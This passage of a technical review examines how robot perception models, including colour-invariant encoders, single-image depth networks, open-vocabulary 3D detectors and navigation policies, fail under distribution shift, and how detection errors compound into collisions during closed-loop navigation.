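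Six encoders came from earlier work. ResNet-50 learned to classify photographs, and two versions of CLIP learned to match images with captions. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and CRL learned by exploring simulated rooms. The others were trained on images collected for the study and included an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, a fine-tuned MAE, and SimCLR, which learns to give altered copies of the same image similar encodings. Two further versions of SimCLR had policies trained in more varied environments.

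The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. The new scenes included four indoor and three outdoor environments.

| Encoder | Training room | Two plain colours | New scenes, plain floor | New scenes, textured floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 92.8 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 10.1 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 87.2 | 52.0 | 24.1 | 6.9 |
| MAE | 93.4 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 25.4 | 5.3 |
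| DINOv2 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 37.4 | 15.2 |
| CRL | 88.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Autoencoder | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 90.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 39.4 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| SimCLR, policy also trained in the encoder's scenes | 76.2 | 45.0 | 44.9 | 30.0 |
| SimCLR, policy also trained in other scenes | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.5 | 42.2 |
| Proposed encoder | 83.8 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 49.4 |

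The paper reports that recolouring reduced the success rates of all the baselines by 35 to 55 per cent relative to training. These figures are percentage points, and the table shows a wider range. CRL, the autoencoder and the fine-tuned MAE fell to almost zero, while one SimCLR version lost only 31 points. Excluding the three that fell to almost zero, the baselines lost 40 to 64 per cent of their training success rates.

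SimCLR and one of its variants did worse in the recoloured scene than in completely new scenes with plain floors. The choice of colours may therefore matter a great deal. The experiment appears to use only one pair of colours, so the drop in performance could be quite different with another.

### How the proposed encoder learned to ignore colour

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues replayed the same robot routes in simulated scenes with identical geometry but different appearances. Each robot position therefore had several images that showed the same layout in different colours and textures. Training pulled the encodings of these matching images together and pushed those of other images apart. For one matching pair, the loss to minimize is

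−log [exp(*s*₊ / *τ*₊) / Σ exp(*s* / *τ*)],

where *s*₊ is the similarity between the two matching encodings and the sum covers every other image in the batch, including the match. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly each pair affects the result.

Ordinary contrastive training uses the same temperature for every pair of images, but this method varies it with how similar the surroundings are according to a simulated lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances around the robot. Two non-matching images with similar lidar readings get a temperature near 10, so training hardly pushes their encodings apart. If the readings are very different, the temperature approaches 0.1 and training pushes the encodings apart much more strongly. The robot needs the lidar only while the encoder is training.

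The lidar contributed less than the paper's title might suggest. With matching images alone, the average success rate in the new scenes was 50.2 per cent. Training the encoder in warehouses and the policy in the photo studio raised it to 59.9 per cent, and adding the lidar-based temperature raised it to 63.6 per cent. That last gain of 3.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, which was almost 8 points.

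The encoder's training scenes also included warehouses with the floor and background removed. Training on such plain surroundings may partly explain its 82.6 per cent success rate in the two-colour scene. On textured floors, which were not in its training scenes, its success rate fell to 49.4 per cent, only 4 points above SimCLR. That test also changed the lighting and reflections, so it doesn't separate the effect of texture from that of light.

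### What recolouring can show about obstacle detectors

The experiment measures whether a complete navigation system reached its goal, not whether the encoder's output still contained information about the obstacles. Even if it did, a policy trained in one room may have responded wrongly to the shifted features. A detector trained on hundreds of rooms, with a labelled box for each object, might handle such shifts better.

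The risk also depends on the model's input, and is greatest for occupancy predictors that use only a colour image. A detector that uses only the positions of points would receive the same input after surfaces were repainted, as long as the new paint didn't affect the depth sensor.

There seems to be no equivalent test available of an obstacle detector or occupancy predictor in which only the colours or lighting change. The recolouring result is a good reason to run one, since many occupancy predictors also depend on networks pre-trained on colour images, but it doesn't measure how many obstacles those predictors would miss.

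Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues also ran ten trials with a real robot, without further training. The robot succeeded in 60 per cent of the indoor trials and 40 per cent of the outdoor trials. They attribute the failures mainly to collisions with kinds of obstacle it hadn't encountered before, including a small square kerb, so an encoder that largely ignores colour can still fail on an unfamiliar shape.

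### Does adding a depth sensor solve the problem?

A depth sensor would probably make the robot less sensitive to recolouring, because a matt wall has the same shape in any colour. But the robot would then also depend on depth readings, which fail on glass, mirrors and polished floors. If it moved from a carpeted flat to an office lobby, these failures could harm its perception more than the reduced sensitivity to colour helps.

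Common benchmarks can make this trade-off look better than it is. The test on Replica, for example, scored FreeOcc's depth-camera version against labels that also came from depth images. If a pane were missing from those images, it would be missing from the labels too, and the error wouldn't lower the score.

Using colour and depth together helps when one is right and the other is wrong, as the GlassRecon results show. An engineer could have the robot mark space as free only when both sources indicate that it is, though this would produce more false obstacles. It still wouldn't guarantee safety, because both sources can be wrong in the same way. For example, a depth network trained on sensor data may have learned to place a glass door at the distance of the wall behind it, which is also where the depth camera places it.

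Sensors that don't use visible or infrared images can break this agreement. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, can detect a pane by the sound it reflects, however transparent the glass is. Zheng and colleagues note that adding such sensors makes the robot more complex and expensive, and that many lack the detail or speed needed for navigation.

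## Whether larger and more varied training data closes the gap

Most of the large performance drops described so far came from models trained on a single dataset. VoteNet's score fell by about half when it moved from ScanNet to another collection of real rooms, and the occupancy predictors that did badly on Replica were trained only on ScanNet. These drops may therefore be due to narrow training, whereas the newest models learn from far more than a thousand rooms.

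Training datasets differ greatly in size. *ZipDepth* (2026) reports that Depth Anything, a network that estimates depth from one image, was trained on about 62 million unlabelled images. The dataset released with *WildDet3D* has 3.7 million 3D boxes in a million photographs, while ScanNet has 36,213 labelled objects. Training on more varied data also seems to transfer better. *Point-MoE* (2025) reports that a strong network for labelling 3D points, when trained on one dataset, did much worse on unfamiliar ones, and that training on several datasets together improved those results.

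### What variety can and cannot supply

More varied data should help with each of the causes of failure described earlier. A detector trained on splayed-leg stools as well as chairs is more likely to place the centre of a new stool correctly. A network trained on images from many cameras can learn how focal length affects apparent size, instead of fitting to a single lens. Labelling more categories leaves fewer objects that the detector is trained to treat as background.

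*WildDet3D* reduces that suppression in another way. Many objects in its training photographs have a 2D box but no usable 3D one. Training doesn't penalize a prediction as a false alarm if it overlaps one of these objects' 2D boxes with an IoU above 0.5, but it still penalizes predictions for objects that have no box at all.

Rare objects remain a problem even in a dataset this large. The part of the WildDet3D data checked by people contains 229,934 boxes in 12,064 categories, an average of about 19 per category, and the uncommon categories probably have far fewer. Software chose the other 93 per cent of the boxes. When people reviewed boxes that the software had given its highest score, they rejected 9.2 per cent.

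A high score can also come from test data that resembles the training data. *Depth Pro 2* (2026) greys out the results of competing depth models that don't meet its zero-shot conditions. The problem is harder to spot when a system combines several pre-trained parts, because a detector never trained on ScanNet may contain a depth network that was.

### Distance from a single image

More varied training data can't add information that an image lacks. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the group behind FreeOcc) give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which may show a wall 1 metre or 5 metres away. They tested 11 recent networks that estimate distance in metres from one image, using 4,406 images from seven datasets of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted distance within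 a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

Seven of the networks can work with or without the camera's true settings, chiefly its focal length, so Jiang and colleagues ran them both ways. The table gives the percentage of images that failed, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Network | Camera settings unknown | Camera settings known |
|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| MoGe-3 | 23.8 | 7.7 |
| MetricAnything (point-map version) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
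| FoundationGeo | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| UniK3D | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Depth Pro | 44.0 | 31.4 |

The comparison between MoGe-2 and MetricAnything comes closest to a test of adding data, because the second network was fine-tuned from the first. *MetricAnything* (2026) scales up training with a mixture of noisy sources. The resulting network failed on about half as many images as MoGe-2 when the camera settings were unknown, but on slightly more when they were known. The extra training seems mainly to have improved its estimates of the camera settings, which a robot's operator can usually look up. That gain may be somewhat inflated, since the training data included DDAD, one of the seven test datasets.

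The range of cameras in the training data appears to matter. *FoundationGeo* (2026) found that UniDepth had an average error of 56.9 per cent on the ETH3D dataset and that MoGe-2 did poorly on another. It attributes its own steadier results partly to training on a broader range of camera models. A survey, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), also identifies mismatched focal lengths as a key bottleneck for zero-shot use.

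In 78.8 per cent of the remaining failures, the network got the shape of the scene right but the scale wrong, placing everything too near or too far. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied each failed prediction by the best single factor, calculated from the true depth, 98.3 per cent no longer failed. A robot doesn't have the true depth, but in principle it could set the scale from one reliable length in the scene.

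Indoor failure rates varied widely between datasets. Across all 18 tests (seven networks run twice and four run once), the networks failed on 1.8 per cent of images from NYUv2, a set of ordinary rooms, 6.3 per cent of those from iBims-1, and 37.5 per cent of those from HAMMER, a dataset of tabletop scenes filmed by a robot arm.

Six of the seven HAMMER scenes were filmed twice along the same path, once with objects on the table and once without. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. An empty table has few features of familiar size, and a robot close to a bare wall or the side of a cabinet may face the same difficulty.

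Even with known camera settings, MoGe-2 and MoGe-3 overestimated distances in the HAMMER scenes by about 20 per cent on average, which is dangerous because a robot could stop too late. On four recordings of flat printed patterns, nearly every network underestimated the distance, which would make a robot stop early. Running several networks together would be of limited help because they often fail on the same images, with at least six of the 11 failing on the same 28.1 per cent of HAMMER images.

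The failure rate is more useful for safety than an average. MoGe-3 had almost the same average accuracy on two datasets, with 92.6 and 92.7 per cent of pixels within the factor of 1.25, but it failed on 0.3 per cent of the images in one and 5.5 per cent in the other. But the failure criterion can miss an error that affects only one obstacle. If a chair fills 5 per cent of an image and the network places it a metre too far away, the image can still pass easily. Errors on the glass doors and mirrors discussed earlier can go undetected in the same way.

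*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) presents perhaps the purest version of the scaling argument. Its model, Vision Banana, starts as an image generator and learns metric depth only from simulated scenes. The paper reports that the model's depth estimate for a photograph from an ordinary device agreed with a distance measured on Google Maps. This is impressive, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

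An extra measurement can sometimes replace extra data. *FocusAnchor* (2026) uses a stack of images taken at different focus settings, so that the amount of blur gives a clue to distance. It builds on an existing depth foundation model and uses only NYUv2 for further training. It had a lower average error on five unfamiliar test sets than competing methods, including one trained on two larger datasets.

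On real image stacks, its average error was 9 per cent lower than that of the strongest competitor. It estimated distance to within 5 per cent of the true value for 58.0 per cent of pixels, compared with 50.5 per cent for the competitor. At the looser limit of 25 per cent, the competitor did slightly better, with 91.8 per cent compared with 90.3. An engineer worried about gross errors might prefer the competitor, although neither figure measures missed obstacles.

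### From 2D names to 3D objects

Image models have far more training data than 3D detectors, and many can find an object from its name. To use one for 3D detection, a system runs it on each camera frame and uses depth to locate the resulting boxes or outlines in the room. This, too, is called lifting. *Zoo3D* (2025) uses lifting to build a detector with no 3D training and reports better results than earlier detectors trained on automatically generated labels.

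Lifting an image model's output into 3D carries over its mistakes. *OpenGaFF* (2026) points out that a 2D model processes only one view at a time, which makes it hard to keep results consistent between views. A sofa may be labeled as one object in one frame and as three cushions in the next, and the system then has to determine how many objects there are.

The loss is large on ScanNet200, a version of ScanNet with 200 categories. *Stream3Dv2* (2026) compares two lifting methods, OVIR-3D and OE-3DIS, with Mask3D, a network trained for the task in 3D, on how well they separate a scene into objects, ignoring the objects' names. Mask3D had an average precision of 39.7 per cent, compared with 14.4 for OVIR-3D and 16.0 for OE-3DIS. When OVIR-3D had to work frame by frame and name the objects, as a moving robot that needed names would, it scored 8.5. MaskClustering, another lifting method, scored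 7.5 under the same conditions.

These scores probably understate how useful lifting is for avoiding obstacles. Splitting a sofa into three pieces lowers a method's score, but the pieces still cover the correct area of floor. The grouping matters more if the robot uses it to decide which measured points count as obstacles.

Recall more closely measures what a robot would miss. *OpenM3D* (2025) reports a mean recall of 0.15 for its open-vocabulary detector on ScanNet200, at an IoU threshold of 0.25. The detector must also name an object correctly for it to count, so this figure doesn't mean that 85 per cent of obstacles went undetected.

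*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* tests how well detectors find objects without category names. It covers the conventional detectors discussed earlier and open-vocabulary 3D detectors retrained with the single prompt "object". The table gives recall at an IoU of 0.25 for detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another, with two detectors from earlier for comparison.

| Detector | ScanNet → SUN RGB-D | SUN RGB-D → ScanNet |
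|---|---|---|
| CoDA (open-vocabulary) | 21.4 | 32.7 |
| OV-Uni3DETR (open-vocabulary) | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| FCAF3D (conventional) | 59.3 | 47.7 |
| OP3Det (no prompt) | 73.1 | 77.9 |

An open vocabulary alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector finds more objects. CoDA did worse than FCAF3D in both directions, and OV-Uni3DETR did better than FCAF3D in only one. Someone also has to choose the prompts for a robot's open-vocabulary detector, and the detector may not draw a box around an obstacle that matches none of them.

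OP3Det provides better evidence that larger training sets help. Its extra labels let it benefit indirectly from the much larger training set of a 2D image model. Trained on SUN RGB-D and tested on ScanNet, it located objects in unfamiliar rooms much better than FCAF3D, with a recall of 37.3 compared with 14.6 at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.5. But even at the looser threshold, it missed more than a fifth of the labelled objects in each dataset.

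### 3D detectors trained on many datasets

Developers can also combine existing 3D datasets. In *3D-MOOD*, Yang, Piccinelli and colleagues (2025) trained an open-vocabulary detector on Omni3D, which brings together six indoor, driving and object-focused datasets with 176,573 training images. The detector needs only a colour image, the camera's settings and the names of the objects to look for.

3D-MOOD begins with Grounding DINO, a model that finds named objects in an image and draws 2D boxes around them. For each object, a second network predicts 12 numbers. Two give the offset from the centre of the 2D box to the point where the object's 3D centre appears in the image. One gives the distance, three give the dimensions and six encode the rotation. The system then uses the offset, the distance and the camera's settings to calculate the position of the 3D box.

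Yang and colleagues made two changes to help the detector work with different cameras. They resized and centred every image on an 800-by-1,333-pixel canvas and adjusted the camera settings to match, which kept the relation between pixels and distance consistent. They also added a component that estimates depth and used its features to predict each box.

3D-MOOD had an average precision of 28.8 on ScanNet, which wasn't in its training data, compared with 20.0 for Cube R-CNN trained on the same six datasets. On ScanNet200, which tested 168 categories, 3D-MOOD scored 6.2 and Cube R-CNN scored 2.1. OVM3D-Det, a lifting method, scored 3.1 even though its depth network had been trained on ScanNet.

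A score of 6.2 is almost three times 2.1 but still very low on a scale of 0 to 100. Cube R-CNN scores zero on categories outside its fixed list because it can't name them. A detector with even modest ability on those categories will have a much higher average. For example, a detector that scored 25 in a quarter of the categories and zero in the rest would average 6.25. Average precision also depends on whether the detector names objects correctly and how it ranks its detections by confidence, so 6.2 doesn't mean 3D-MOOD finds only 6 per cent of objects.

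The matching rule was already lenient. Yang and colleagues considered IoU too strict for small or thin objects, because a distance error of a few centimetres can leave no overlap. They therefore accepted a box if its centre was close enough to the true centre, and averaged the results over distance limits from 0.5 to 1.0 times the true box's radius. The paper doesn't label the ScanNet200 scores as using this rule, but they fit its formula for the overall Open Detection Score. With the same detections, the average precision for doors was 24.2 under the distance rule and 2.0 under IoU.

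A model may score well under this rule and still put a robot in danger. If "radius" means half the diagonal of the box, a chair 0.6 metres wide, 0.6 deep and 0.9 high has a radius of 0.62 metres. A box shifted sideways by 0.3 metres would pass the strictest limit but cover only half of the chair.

The 3D-MOOD experiments also help to separate the effect of a better design from that of more varied data. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on one of three indoor datasets and tested it on the other two. It beat Cube R-CNN in every such test, but like other models trained on one dataset, it still did worse on unfamiliar ones, scoring 43 to 67 per cent lower than a version trained on the dataset being tested.

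For Cube R-CNN, adding Omni3D's outdoor data to its indoor training data made almost no difference on ScanNet. Average precision rose from 19.5 to 20.0, while the Open Detection Score fell from 20.5 to 19.5. Even 3D-MOOD did much worse on unfamiliar categories in ScanNet, with an Open Detection Score of 15.7, compared with 34.7 on familiar ones.

*WildDet3D* improved on this considerably, with an Open Detection Score of 48.9 on ScanNet compared with 31.5 for 3D-MOOD. Both detectors had learned their 3D boxes from Omni3D, so the gain didn't come from the million new photographs. *WildDet3D* takes its image and depth encoders from two large pre-trained models, SAM 3 and LingBot-Depth, and its developers left most of both encoders unchanged. The broader training of those encoders may explain much of the improvement, although the two detectors also differ in design.

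On the new benchmark released with *WildDet3D*, the gap was far wider, with *WildDet3D* scoring 22.6 and 3D-MOOD 2.3. However, the test photographs come from the same image collections as *WildDet3D*'s new 3D training data, while 3D-MOOD had learned to predict 3D boxes only from Omni3D.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that the detector's main difficulty was placing objects at the right distance, which agrees with the scale errors found by Jiang and colleagues. Giving *WildDet3D* each object's position in the image raised its score from 22.6 to only 24.8, while supplying depth as well as the object's name raised it to 41.6. However, the photographs came without measured depth, so the developers used estimates from MoGe-2 to place the benchmark's boxes, and people then chose the best boxes by eye. If MoGe-2 put an entire scene at the wrong distance, the boxes treated as correct could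 be wrong too.

*Detect Anything 3D in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar limit with another detector trained on many datasets. Even when given each object's position in the image, the detector had an average precision of only 15.83 to 21.36 on three datasets with unfamiliar cameras.

Combining datasets can also mean that the operator has to choose a setting for each new building. *STAR* (2026) trains a network to label 3D points using three indoor datasets, with a separate setting for each. In a new building, the operator has to pick the setting whose training data most resemble the new scans, or STAR can pick it from information about how the scans were made. A wrong choice could waste some of the benefit of the varied training.

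### Pre-trained navigation policies on real robots

None of these benchmarks records whether a robot hits anything. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma et al., 2026) does report collisions, but it tests complete navigation policies, which turn camera images directly into movements. These policies have no separate detector or obstacle map to inspect, so a collision could result from poor perception or from a bad decision based on correct perception.

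The study tested five policies (GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer) without further training. For each route, a person first drove the robot to the goal while its camera recorded images. The policy then had to follow those images in order. Because the robots had pictures of each place in advance, this test is easier than entering a completely unknown building.

Bunker, a tracked robot, drove a 3.7-metre corridor, a 28-metre loop through an office and a 19-metre route across a snowy car park. Spot, a four-legged robot, climbed stairs and looked for the correct door in a 20-metre test. Spot's own controller prevents collisions, so the published counts come from Bunker's two indoor routes. Each run ended at the first collision.

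| Policy | Runs with a collision, corridor | Runs with a collision, office loop |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested |

In the office, the robot hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. Guerrier and colleagues call this setting familiar because the policies' training data included offices, so the collisions don't measure the effect of unfamiliar surroundings alone. The samples are also tiny. A robot that collides on half of its runs has a one-in-eight chance of completing three runs without a collision. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot collides on fewer than 1 run in 100 would take about 300 collision-free runs.

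To test visual change, Guerrier and colleagues added motion blur or sun flare to the stored route images but not to the live camera images. They tried this only in the corridor, with the two policies that had succeeded there. GNM recognized its goal in 3 of 6 altered runs and ViNT in 5 of 6, whereas each had recognized it in all three normal runs. The published results for the altered runs don't include collisions, so they don't show whether the robot would also miss more obstacles.

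On the snowy route, all four policies tested signalled that they had reached the goal on every run. GNM finished an average of 1.1 metres from it, but ViNT and NoMaD finished about 10 metres away. An evaluation that relied on this signal would have counted every run as a success.

The results don't refute the scaling argument, because these policies had relatively little training data. GNM learned from 70 hours of robot driving and ViNT from 80. Guerrier and colleagues argue, under the heading "Data is not enough", that the newer policies became more complex without enough additional data. They also think the existing recordings contain too few obstacles and recoveries from mistakes. If so, more recordings of people driving robots safely down corridors would do little to teach a policy how to avoid a chair it is about to hit.

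## How the robot's own movement turns perception errors into collisions

A cross-dataset test scores a model on a fixed set of images. On a moving robot, the model's detections affect the robot's route, and the route determines which images the camera captures next. One error can therefore change the viewpoints from which the model has to detect other objects.

If a chair stands between the quadruped described earlier and its goal, and the detector's box leaves out the chair's left legs, the map marks the floor there as free and the planner sends the robot close past that side. The camera's 70-degree field of view covers a strip of the room 4.2 metres wide from 3 metres away, but only 1.4 metres wide from 1 metre away. Closer than 1 metre, the camera measures no depth. The robot then has only a close, partial view of the chair and may never reach the spot from which the whole chair would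 have been easy to detect.

Dixit and colleagues saw a similar case in their trials, where the detector found a chair more easily from one side than from the front. When the chair faced a robot that used the detector with almost no safety margin, the robot missed the chair and crashed into it.

Closed-loop distribution shift also undermines attempts to measure a detector's errors in advance, as Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) describe in the longer journal version of *Perceive With Confidence*. An engineer drives the robot through some rooms, records the detector's errors and enlarges its boxes enough to cover most of them. With larger boxes, the planner chooses different routes. The robot then sees the furniture from positions that were rare or absent in the recordings, so the measured error rate no longer applies.

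Mei and colleagues assume that only the robot moves in the room. People make the loop harder to analyse because their movements change in response to the robot's. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this interaction for robots moving among other agents. Its method sets a margin from recorded movements, runs the robot with that margin, records how the other agents respond and updates the margin, repeating the process until the margin stops changing.

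### The parallel with imitation learning

Mei and colleagues, citing Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), compare the shift to a known problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The expert's recordings cover the situations a competent driver gets into. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains how a small mistake can take the robot into a situation the expert rarely met, where further mistakes are more likely.

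In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy errs with probability *ε* at each step while it is in familiar situations, and after its first error does everything wrong. An error at the first of *T* steps spoils all *T* of them, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *ε* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2.

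If *ε* is 0.001, the policy averages 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If its errors had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Later research suggests that how fast errors compound depends partly on the kind of command the policy gives. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound more mildly when the policy chooses from a list of separate actions, and a different training loss may then remove the penalty for longer tasks. Robots mostly use continuous commands, such as speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such commands, errors can grow exponentially with task length, even if the system being controlled is stable. For example, if each step enlarged a deviation by 10 per cent, the deviation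 would be 117 times as large after 50 steps.

The usual remedy is data aggregation, or DAgger. The learned policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches, and developers add these examples to the training data and retrain. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that such methods have outperformed plain copying in many experiments, but suggests that some of the benefit may be unrelated to task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that expert data with good coverage can prevent errors from compounding. Mei and colleagues apply a similar idea to perception by checking the detector from positions all over a room, including ones a sensible route would avoid.

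The square law comes from a worst-case calculation in which the policy never recovers from an error, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for a robot with a map and a planner. That robot's detector may miss a chair from one side but find it easily from the next position. Whether the robot benefits from the better view depends on how it updates its map. Mei and colleagues count misdetections per run, so their results don't show whether one error makes the next more likely.

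### How one bad frame can erase a chair

Suppose a detector misses a chair in 1 per cent of frames and each frame is independent of the others. The chance of at least one miss in 100 frames is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

Successive frames show nearly the same view, so their errors aren't independent. If the detector were either right or wrong for ten frames at a time, 100 frames would give it only ten separate chances to miss the chair. The chance of at least one miss would fall to 10 per cent, but each miss would last ten frames.

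The quadruped's map keeps only the overlap of successive boxes, so a single missed detection can erase an obstacle. A chair that the detector has boxed correctly 50 times disappears from the map if the next frame has no box there and the spot is in the camera's view. The chair stays off the map even if the detector finds it again one frame later.

Many mapping systems instead combine evidence across frames. In a simple version, each detection multiplies the odds that a place is occupied by four, and each frame without one divides them by four. If the odds start even, nine detections and one miss give odds of 65,536 to 1 that the chair is there. A chair missed in the first three frames and detected in the next five would have odds of 16 to 1, while the quadruped's map would have lost it permanently.

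Adding up evidence works less well when errors are correlated. If a chair faces the robot and the detector misses it in ten successive frames, the map counts these misses as ten separate pieces of evidence and puts the odds against the chair being there at about a million to one. The detector then needs ten correct frames to bring the odds back to even. With one update per second and a walking speed of 0.4 metres per second, the robot covers 4 metres in that time, which may be more than its distance from the chair.

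Mei and colleagues had a good reason to choose the stricter rule. Their boxes have a safety margin of about 0.75 metres on each side, so a chair 0.6 metres wide becomes a block 2.1 metres wide. Five such blocks could cover a third of an 8 by 8 metre room. The overlap rule trims these blocks quickly, and it is safe as long as every box contains the whole chair, because the overlap then does too.

The same rule puts a detector without a large margin at a disadvantage. Its boxes are often too small or slightly misplaced, and the overlap of several such boxes is smaller still. Mei and colleagues ran the other methods through the same pipeline and did not test them with a map that adds up evidence. Their comparisons therefore measure how well each method works with this map, and a plain detector might have missed fewer obstacles with a different map.

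### Simulated rooms with chairs

The main simulated test used 100 new rooms, each with one to five chairs from 3D-FRONT placed at random. The robot had 140 seconds to get within 1 metre of a goal about 7 metres away. In each frame, the software used the 15 highest-confidence boxes from 3DETR, so even a low-confidence box could mark an obstacle.

Mei and colleagues compared several ways of using these boxes. The plainest was to take them as they were. They also fine-tuned 3DETR on 100 rooms like those in the test. A third method enlarged the boxes by 0.05 metres, enough to keep the error rate at 15 per cent or less when averaged over rooms and viewpoints. Their own method set the margin from the worst error at any of the sampled viewpoints in each room, which raised it to 0.75 metres. (The next section explains how they calculated it and what it guarantees.)

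The plain detector, the fine-tuned detector and the average-error margin all had misdetections in more than 65 per cent of the rooms, so a hundred rooms of extra training alone didn't solve the problem. With the average-error margin, the robot had misdetections in 67 per cent of the rooms but collided in only 1 per cent. With the worst-case margin, it had misdetections in 7 per cent and no collisions, and it reached the goal in 90 per cent. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

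Mei and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb that enlarged a box more when its confidence score was lower. The robot reached the goal in 97 per cent of runs, but had misdetections in 67 per cent and collisions in 3 per cent. The confidence score was evidently a poor predictor of how much of a chair lay outside the box.

The average-error margin could have failed even without closed-loop shift. That margin allows an error at 15 per cent of viewpoints, but a single error counts against the whole run. If a robot updated its map 28 times and each update had an independent 15 per cent chance of error, 99 per cent of runs would contain a misdetection, even if the robot visited the same mixture of viewpoints used to set the margin. The accumulation of errors over frames could therefore explain most of the difference between the two margins.

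### Why most missed chairs were never hit

Most misdetections do not lead to collisions because the robot's path covers only a small part of the room. A robot 0.3 metres wide that walks 7 metres in a straight line will hit a chair 0.6 metres wide if the chair's centre lies in a strip 0.9 metres across. The strip covers 6.3 square metres, or 10 per cent of the room. A chair placed at random and missed completely would therefore block about one straight route in ten.

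Most misdetections are also smaller than a missing chair, since an exposed strip a few centimetres wide counts as one. The box includes empty space, such as the area around the backrest, that the robot could enter without touching the chair. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the missed obstacles may not have mattered to the robot's path.

They tested this by putting one chair on the straight line between the start and the goal. They calculated new margins for these rooms, 0.06 metres based on the average error and 0.6 metres based on the worst case, and ran each method in 100 new rooms. The robot had to get within 2 metres of the goal.

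| Method | Collided | Reached the goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3DETR | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Average-error margin | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Worst-case margin | 4% | 66% | 30% |

Moving one chair into the robot's path raised the collision rate for the average-error margin from 1 to 29 per cent, even though the rooms now held fewer chairs on average. A low collision rate in a sparsely furnished room is therefore weak evidence that the robot's map is right.

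The worst-case margin prevented most of these collisions but didn't get the robot to its goal any more often than plain 3DETR. In 30 per cent of runs, the robot neither collided nor arrived, which is much better than a collision but still a problem for an operator who needs deliveries made. The journal version's claim of 100 per cent safety in simulation fits the main test but not this one, where the robot collided in 4 per cent of runs. That rate is still well within the 15 per cent that the method allows.

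### Changing the planner

In one experiment, Mei and colleagues varied the closed-loop shift by changing how the planner chooses intermediate targets. They first gave equal weight to the cost of reaching a target and the distance from there to the goal, then gave the distance to the goal ten times the weight. They kept the detector and the rule for setting each margin the same.

To measure the shift, they calculated the KL divergence between the positions and speeds that the robot reached and those sampled for calibration:

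KL = Σ *p*(*s*) × log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)],

where *p*(*s*) is the share of the robot's time spent in state *s* and *q*(*s*) is that state's share of the calibration sample. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it would be 2.09 for a robot that divided its time evenly among an eighth of equally likely calibration states and avoided the rest, and 2.72 for one that used only a fifteenth of them.

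| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | KL divergence | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average-error | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst-case | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

Mei and colleagues write that greater shift leads to more misdetections and to higher collision rates for the average-error margin. In their table, misdetections rose from 54 to 64 per cent, which weakly supports the first claim, but collisions fell from 14 to 2 per cent, which contradicts the second.

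If each figure comes from 100 separate runs, the 95 per cent interval for the rise in misdetections runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 24. Chance alone could have produced the increase. The fall in collisions is much harder to attribute to chance, with an interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. (If the robot faced the same 100 rooms with both settings, a room-by-room comparison could narrow these intervals.)

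A change of route can easily have opposite effects on the two measures. For example, a new route across open floor might lead the robot to see five chairs at awkward angles and map one badly, but pass none of them closely. This would add a misdetection and remove a chance to collide. Mei and colleagues don't analyse the routes, so the reason for the fall remains unclear.

The KL divergence also measures only how unusual the robot's positions are, not how hard it is to detect chairs from them. A robot that kept to the easiest corner of the room would have a high divergence and few errors. There is a hint of this problem in the table, where the size of the margin made far more difference than the amount of shift. The worst-case margin with the heavier weight and the average-error margin with equal weights had almost the same divergence, 2.04 and 2.09, but misdetections occurred in 2 per cent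 of runs with the first and 54 per cent with the second.

The planner test's results are also hard to reconcile with those of the main test. Mei and colleagues say that they used exactly the same set-up for both. In the main test, the average-error margin gave 67 per cent misdetections and 1 per cent collisions, but the planner test with equal weights gave 54 per cent misdetections and 14 per cent collisions. Some unreported difference between the tests, such as the selection of rooms, seems to have mattered as much as the change they meant to study.

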